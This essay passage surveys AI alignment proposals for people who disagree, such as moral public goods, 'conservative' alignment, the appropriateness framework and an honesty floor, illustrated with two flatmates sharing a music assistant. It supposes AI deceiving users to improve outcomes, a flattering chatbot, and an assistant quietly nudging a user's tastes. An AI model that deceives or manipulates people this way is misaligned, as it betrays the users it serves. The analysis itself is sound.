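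Rescaling also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. In the flat, Ana valued Quiet, Low and Loud at 0, 6 and 10, and Ben valued them at 10, 7 and 0. If someone suggests an all-night party, which Ana values at 5 and Ben at −90, Ben's range becomes −90 to 10, and his rescaled values for the original options become 10, 9.7 and 9. The sums are now 10, 15.7 and 19, and the party's is only 5, so the assistant switches from Low to Loud, Ana's favorite.

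When wants have no limit, the top of the range also depends on how much there is to divide. A hundred units are worth 1 point to Ben when the stock is 1,000, but 0.001 points when it is a million. A designer could fix the range in advance, but would then have to choose the amount beyond which Ben's gains stop counting.

### Trade between people with unbounded wants

People who want different things can sometimes do better by trading than by following a rule for dividing resources. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explore this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose one group would be content with a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way, and another wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

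This works because the first group's wants have a limit, at least on a cosmic scale. Other trades rely on hybrid goods, which serve two sets of values at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful when both sides have linear preferences. One side's best use of a galaxy is then likely to be nearly worthless to the other, and a compromise may be little better than each keeping its own share. Even a perfect hybrid of the two uses could only double what two equal parties get, since each would go from having half the resources used as it wants to having all of them used that way. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, may have less room to trade with each other than either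 has with an environmentalist.

Growth may make linear preferences more important. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants whose gains shrink quickly and spend the rest of their money on those whose gains shrink slowly or not at all. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a person who values *x* dollars of basic goods at √*x* and *y* dollars of a personal luxury at 0.025*y*. This person spends every dollar after the first $400 on the luxury, so their wants are linear beyond that point. If each party in Drexler's example had such wants and started with $5,000, the threshold for fighting would be 44% instead of 7.8%. Forethought adds that people with linear preferences are more willing to take big gambles and could end up controlling most of the resources.

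The same analysis finds a kind of trade that works well with linear preferences, provided that people share at least one want. In its simplest example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something that everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each person gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value 1,000 times as much as one galaxy of simulations.

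Forethought calls such a good a moral public good, because people have moral reasons for wanting it to exist and everyone who wants it benefits, no matter who pays. A more detailed example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone values basics, a personal luxury and a shared good. Each person values the shared good at 5 × 10⁻¹² for each dollar that anyone spends on it.

| | Basics | Personal luxuries | Shared good |
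|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on luxuries, for a value of 20 + 240 = 260. With coordination, each spends $100 on basics and shares in the benefit of $99 trillion, for a value of 10 + 495 = 505. Coordination nearly doubles the value each person gets, although nobody has become less selfish and total resources haven't grown.

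Even this target isn't free of conflict, because each person would most like to keep spending on luxuries while everyone else contributes. That person would get 260 + 495 = 755.

Governments fund shared goods by taxing people, and Forethought considers this the best available approach, even though taxes also make people pay for things they don't value. Voluntary contracts have trouble with free riders. A contract that requires all 10 billion people to sign fails if one refuses, but if it requires only 90% of them, each person has a reason to refuse and hope that enough others sign. People might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, expecting others to fund it, and if everyone did this, the good would go unfunded and no one would still want it.

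The size of the gain depends on the assumptions. In the detailed example, at least 5 billion people have to coordinate before the shared good is worth funding. If people spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes regardless of what it achieves, as many donors seem to do now, they won't spend more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper. People also need to agree on what the shared good is. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to people elsewhere would rather coordinate with 1 billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. A group could also agree on something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

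Threats are another obstacle to these trades. If one party cares about animals and another doesn't, the second could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless the first hands over resources. The first party is then worse off whether it complies or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. They are also unsure whether the parties could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or keep it in place.

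## Whether removing conflict is the right aim

Where no conflict-free target exists, a designer could still treat one as an ideal and try to get as close to it as possible. Some writers think this would be a mistake, because people would lose something valuable if their conflicts disappeared.

David Manheim and Ram Rachum, who both work on AI safety, argue this in a forum essay, *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment* (2025). Rachum describes the essay as a side project in *Research update* (2025). They use "conservative" to mean wanting to keep social rules as they are, whatever those rules are, and "liberal" to mean wanting to remove a rule unless someone can justify it. Some readers objected to these definitions, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

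### The case for keeping conflict

The argument has three premises:

1. Systems that keep satisfying people's preferences will dissolve disagreement.
2. Disagreement and limits are part of what gives life meaning.
3. A powerful system that maximises something simple will destroy whatever its objective leaves out.

Manheim and Rachum conclude that AI should help communities carry on their disputes within rules, instead of ending the disputes.

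Manheim and Rachum fear a future in which everything adapts to the individual, so nobody has to compromise and a culture becomes a set of options to pick from. A teenager might get virtual challenges that feel deeply meaningful, while no adult ever forbids her anything. Evidence from present systems gives mixed support to the premise that nobody would have to compromise. The flattering chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested left people less willing to make up after a quarrel. A system that serves people one at a time may spare them compromise but make their disagreements harder to settle.

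The case for the second premise comes from family life. A child asks to stay up late, then asks why weekends can't be different, and treats every exception as a precedent. Parents who have to defend each rule separately will lose the rules one by one, even if the rules matter as a group. A curfew hurts, but it also shows the child that someone cares enough to set one. This is a good argument for limits, which few people would reject altogether, but a weaker one for conflict, since a child who went to bed cheerfully would get the same care.

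In a sequel, *Messy on Purpose* (2025), Manheim and Rachum ask whether they have Stockholm syndrome, an attachment to the limits that hold people captive. They answer that disease and suffering are worth fighting, but that people need a life worth living once those fights are over. Their answer doesn't fully remove the suspicion, since people often come to value a limit because they can't escape it, and those who have always lived with conflict may be poor judges of a life with less.

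The third premise repeats the King Midas problem, because the designer forgot to include friction among the things to preserve. A system built to reduce pain would start with the pain that people inflict on each other. Eventually it would also try to reduce the pain of being refused something, by removing the restriction and then protecting people from the consequences.

A defender of Russell's first principle could accept all this. If people prefer to settle their own disputes, a machine serving their preferences would let them, just as it would sometimes decline to tie their shoelaces. But that preference may not show in any single choice. Whenever Ana and Ben are tired in the evening, they may both prefer to let the assistant decide. After a year of this, they no longer talk about music, though neither of them chose to stop.

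### Enemies and adversaries

Manheim and Rachum draw on agonistic democracy (from the Greek word for a contest), a theory associated mainly with the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe takes up a claim by Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party, that politics rests on a distinction between friends and enemies. She agrees that politics will always involve conflict, but thinks democratic institutions can turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who try to win but accept each other's right to keep arguing. Adversaries are also committed to shared principles such as liberty and equality, though they disagree about what these require.

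Mouffe criticizes Habermas's ideal of people reasoning their way to agreement. In her view, every settlement leaves some people out, and presenting it as the rational outcome makes it harder for them to challenge. If they find no legitimate way to fight for their side, they may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Ana and Ben are adversaries in her sense if they argue about the volume every week and either can reopen the question, but neither tries to get the other evicted.

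Mouffe's theory supports only part of the conservative argument. It gives a reason to keep political decisions open to challenge, but not a reason to think that friction makes private life meaningful. She also writes from the left and wants conflict kept open so that people can overturn existing arrangements, which makes her theory an awkward basis for defending existing rules.

### Solving conflicts for people

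Manheim and Rachum oppose, among other proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed in 2004. Such a system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, and act on those wishes where they agreed. Manheim and Rachum object that this assumes people's values will converge.

A reader of the essay replied that convergence is only a prediction. If people's reflective wishes had nothing in common, the procedure would stop with an error. If their wishes overlapped in part, the system would help with the shared ones and could leave people to settle the rest.

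Suppose that Ana and Ben would agree on reflection that Ben should be able to sleep before work and that Ana should sometimes hear her music loud, but would not agree on how often. The next evening is a Tuesday and Ben works on Wednesday, so the assistant turns the music off at eleven. Before then it leaves the dial alone, which can still favor one of them. If the stereo stays silent until the flatmates agree, Ben gets Quiet whenever they don't. If the first person home sets the dial, Ana usually gets Loud because she is usually home first. A system that acts only on shared wishes still needs a rule for everything else, and people may disagree about that rule too.

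Manheim conceded that the procedure could stop where wishes conflict, but said that people who favour it generally expect disagreements to disappear. He also doubted that most people have a coherent set of reflective wishes anywhere near what they want now. If he is right, the procedure might have little to act on even for one person.

Manheim added that, if the agonistic theory is right, any solution designed to resolve conflict efficiently will destroy something people value. The reader pointed out that this would also count against democracy, markets and mediation, and asked whether people should wage war instead of talking. Manheim answered that he doesn't think conflict is good in itself. He objects to solutions that bypass the people involved, so that they never work out the problem themselves.

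This claim is much narrower and more plausible. It mostly permits the Habermas Machine, whose participants still do the arguing, but counts against the AI representatives in *Habermolt*. It would let the assistant suggest headphones to Ana and Ben, but not order a pair and treat the matter as settled. It is harder to say whether it permits markets, because one attraction of a price is that buyers don't have to argue about who needs the last loaf more.

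Some people are also glad to hand conflicts over, like the participants in the *MAP* trial who found them draining. An assistant that made these people work through every dispute would impose on them a particular view of how to live well.

In another exchange, a reader suggested that strict rules suit hard times and looser ones suit abundance, which AI is likely to bring. Manheim expects just as much conflict among people who have plenty, because they want scarcity and will find new things to be short of. Washing machines and internet access were once impossible luxuries, and many people now see them as basic needs. The research on positional preferences partly supports him. But if people keep creating new conflicts however much they have, satisfying their preferences won't end disagreement, which casts doubt on his first premise.

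### What keeps disagreement peaceful

Manheim and Rachum want conflict to continue within rules, so their approach depends on the rules holding. One critic argued that the rules hold now mainly because people depend on one another, and that AI could end that dependence. Nobody can rule alone, and hardly anyone can thrive outside society, so people put up with a lot of disagreement to stay in it.

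Suppose sharing the flat saves each flatmate money and chores worth 5 an evening. Ana gives up 4 by living with Low instead of Loud, and Ben gives up 3 by living with Low instead of Quiet, so both are better off staying. If AI makes living alone so cheap and easy that sharing is worth only 2, both are better off leaving. Two flatmates can part without much harm, but groups in the same country can't separate so easily. A group that no longer needs the others' work also has less reason to respect their votes.

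Another critic expects competition to have a similar effect, because communities that keep their traditional barriers will lose resources to those that drop them. Manheim replied that the essay never claimed existing norms could survive such changes, and that he and Rachum wanted to decide which future was worth aiming for before asking how to reach it. His reply describes the essay fairly but doesn't answer the criticism. In *Messy on Purpose*, Manheim and Rachum go further and say that people will not stay in control indefinitely if they build AI smarter than themselves. Someone who expects to lose the power to enforce rules has a strong reason to want as little conflict as possible between people and AI, even if conflict helps give life meaning.

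### Responsibilities instead of goals

*Messy on Purpose* sketches how to build AI that leaves room for conflict. A system would have responsibilities, such as following existing norms and keeping its effects broadly acceptable, instead of a goal to maximise. Manheim and Rachum compare a right to pursue happiness, which requires others only to avoid undue interference, with a right to happiness, which would oblige somebody to change the world until everyone was happy. Communities would hand over only powers they could take back, and would do so by public decision, with limits on speed, opportunities for a veto and expiry dates.

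On Tuesday evening, such an assistant would apply whatever Ana and Ben had already agreed, such as stopping music at eleven. If Ana asked it to decide about Friday, it would tell her to talk to Ben. If both of them gave it control of the dial, that control might lapse after a month unless they renewed it. This cautious design would stop the assistant from gradually changing anyone's taste, provided the flatmates had thought to include a rule against it.

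Part of the case for this design rests on a mistake about Arrow's theorem, which covers only procedures based on rankings and doesn't imply anything about what happens to the losers afterwards. Manheim and Rachum take it to mean that we must either live with conflict or ignore the losing cultures and eventually erase them. But when the assistant adds up values and plays Low, Ben still likes quiet as much as before.

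Their third essay, *12 Angry Agents, or: A Plan for AI Empathy*, proposes training AI agents through conflict with one another, in the hope that they will develop something like empathy. When an agent's reward fell below a threshold, noise in its neural network would make it perform worse, much as pain impairs people. An agent that needed a partner's help might learn to avoid hurting the partner. Manheim and Rachum acknowledge that a rival might instead learn to cause the pain, and they call the idea a wild guess.

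### Rules for people who will go on disagreeing

A designer can plan for lasting disagreement without believing that it makes life meaningful. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) trace many alignment proposals to the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They doubt this, and propose that designers treat persistent disagreement as the normal case and build systems to manage it.

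They call their approach the appropriateness framework because what is appropriate depends on the setting. A joke might suit a pub but not a funeral, for example. The framework's four principles are that a system should fit its behaviour to the context, that communities should be able to customise it, that it should keep adapting as norms change, and that several overlapping authorities should govern it instead of one.

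Suppose Ana and Ben have a custom of alternating between Loud one evening and Quiet the next. On Tuesday, which is Ana's turn, the assistant plays Loud until the building's rules require quiet. The flat upstairs may have a different custom, which the assistant there follows. If Ben begins to complain, the assistant treats the custom as open to revision.

Respecting a custom can leave people worse off. Over two evenings, taking turns is worth 10 to each flatmate, while two evenings of Low would be worth 12 to Ana and 14 to Ben. An assistant that maximised the sum of their values would switch to Low immediately. One built on the framework could mention the gain but would wait for the flatmates to change their custom. The delay protects them if the assistant has misjudged their values, which could easily happen if it inferred them from behaviour alone.

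Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as assistant. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate these standards. The researchers hope that people with very different values could accept the same standards because everyone benefits from them.

For example, Ana and Ben might agree that their assistant must give them both the same facts, not change one person's tastes for the other's benefit, and avoid any option that either has marked as unbearable. If Ana has marked Quiet and Ben has marked Loud, the assistant plays Low on Tuesday. An assistant that adds up their values would make the same choice, but it would have to compare how strongly they feel.

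Ana and Ben may also come into conflict over the standards themselves, since each gains from being able to mark more options as unbearable. But a standard covers many evenings, and Ana may be the one who needs sleep next month, so their interests probably overlap more when they discuss standards than when they discuss tonight. Unequal bargaining power is a more serious problem. If Ben could easily afford to move out and Ana couldn't, he could insist on standards that suit him.

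### When the agreement is bad

People can also freely agree on something harmful. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that the procedure may end up endorsing harmful values if the people negotiating hold them. The same objection applies to an assistant whose responsibility is to follow existing norms.

Their evidence is that many common values conflict with the kind of society people say they want. Surveys they cite found that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly, and that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. They also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This is weaker evidence because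 it measures what people believe happens rather than what they approve of.

Kazeev and Phan see tolerance of bribery as a rational response to corrupt institutions, which makes it much like an adaptive preference. An assistant that followed local custom by helping people hire their relatives or arrange informal payments would strengthen the institutions that made the custom necessary.

One proposal is to set a minimum standard, or "floor", that no preference can override. Under this proposal, the system should aim for competence, roughly meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it should adapt to local language and conventions, and to matters on which people reasonably differ, such as individual independence and duty to family. On those matters, it should also present the range of reasonable views.

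Honesty is a limit on the system rather than part of its objective, because a system judged only by results would find lies that improve them. For example, patients who have too much confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so exaggerating its benefits could keep more patients on it. The same problem is one objection to coherent extrapolated volition. If people's idealised selves approved of some lies told out of kindness, a system that followed their wishes would tell those lies.

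Critics could say that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that they defend it from within a tradition, but reply that we can check each part against something other than its popularity. We can compare factual claims with reality, advice with its results, and a system's statements with what it internally treats as true. We can judge lawfulness by how predictably and impersonally rules apply.

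This floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want. It deals fairly well with physical punishment, because a parent who hits a child but wants the child to be healthy is using a harmful method. But they also expect it to stop AI from endorsing caste segregation. A society could arguably practise segregation under predictable rules without anyone making a false factual claim. Requiring competence wouldn't rule it out either, because they let the user's goal determine what counts as success. To exclude segregation reliably, they would need a principle about how people ought to treat one another, which no outside benchmark can supply.

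People can reasonably disagree about the volume in the flat, so the floor doesn't determine whether the assistant should play Quiet, Low or Loud on Tuesday. It does prohibit the assistant from telling Ben that Ana had a terrible day if she didn't, or that the noise is harmless if he is sleeping badly, and from helping Ana break a noise law. But the floor doesn't clearly prevent the assistant from turning the music up slightly each night until Ben comes to like it, as long as it tells him the truth when he asks.
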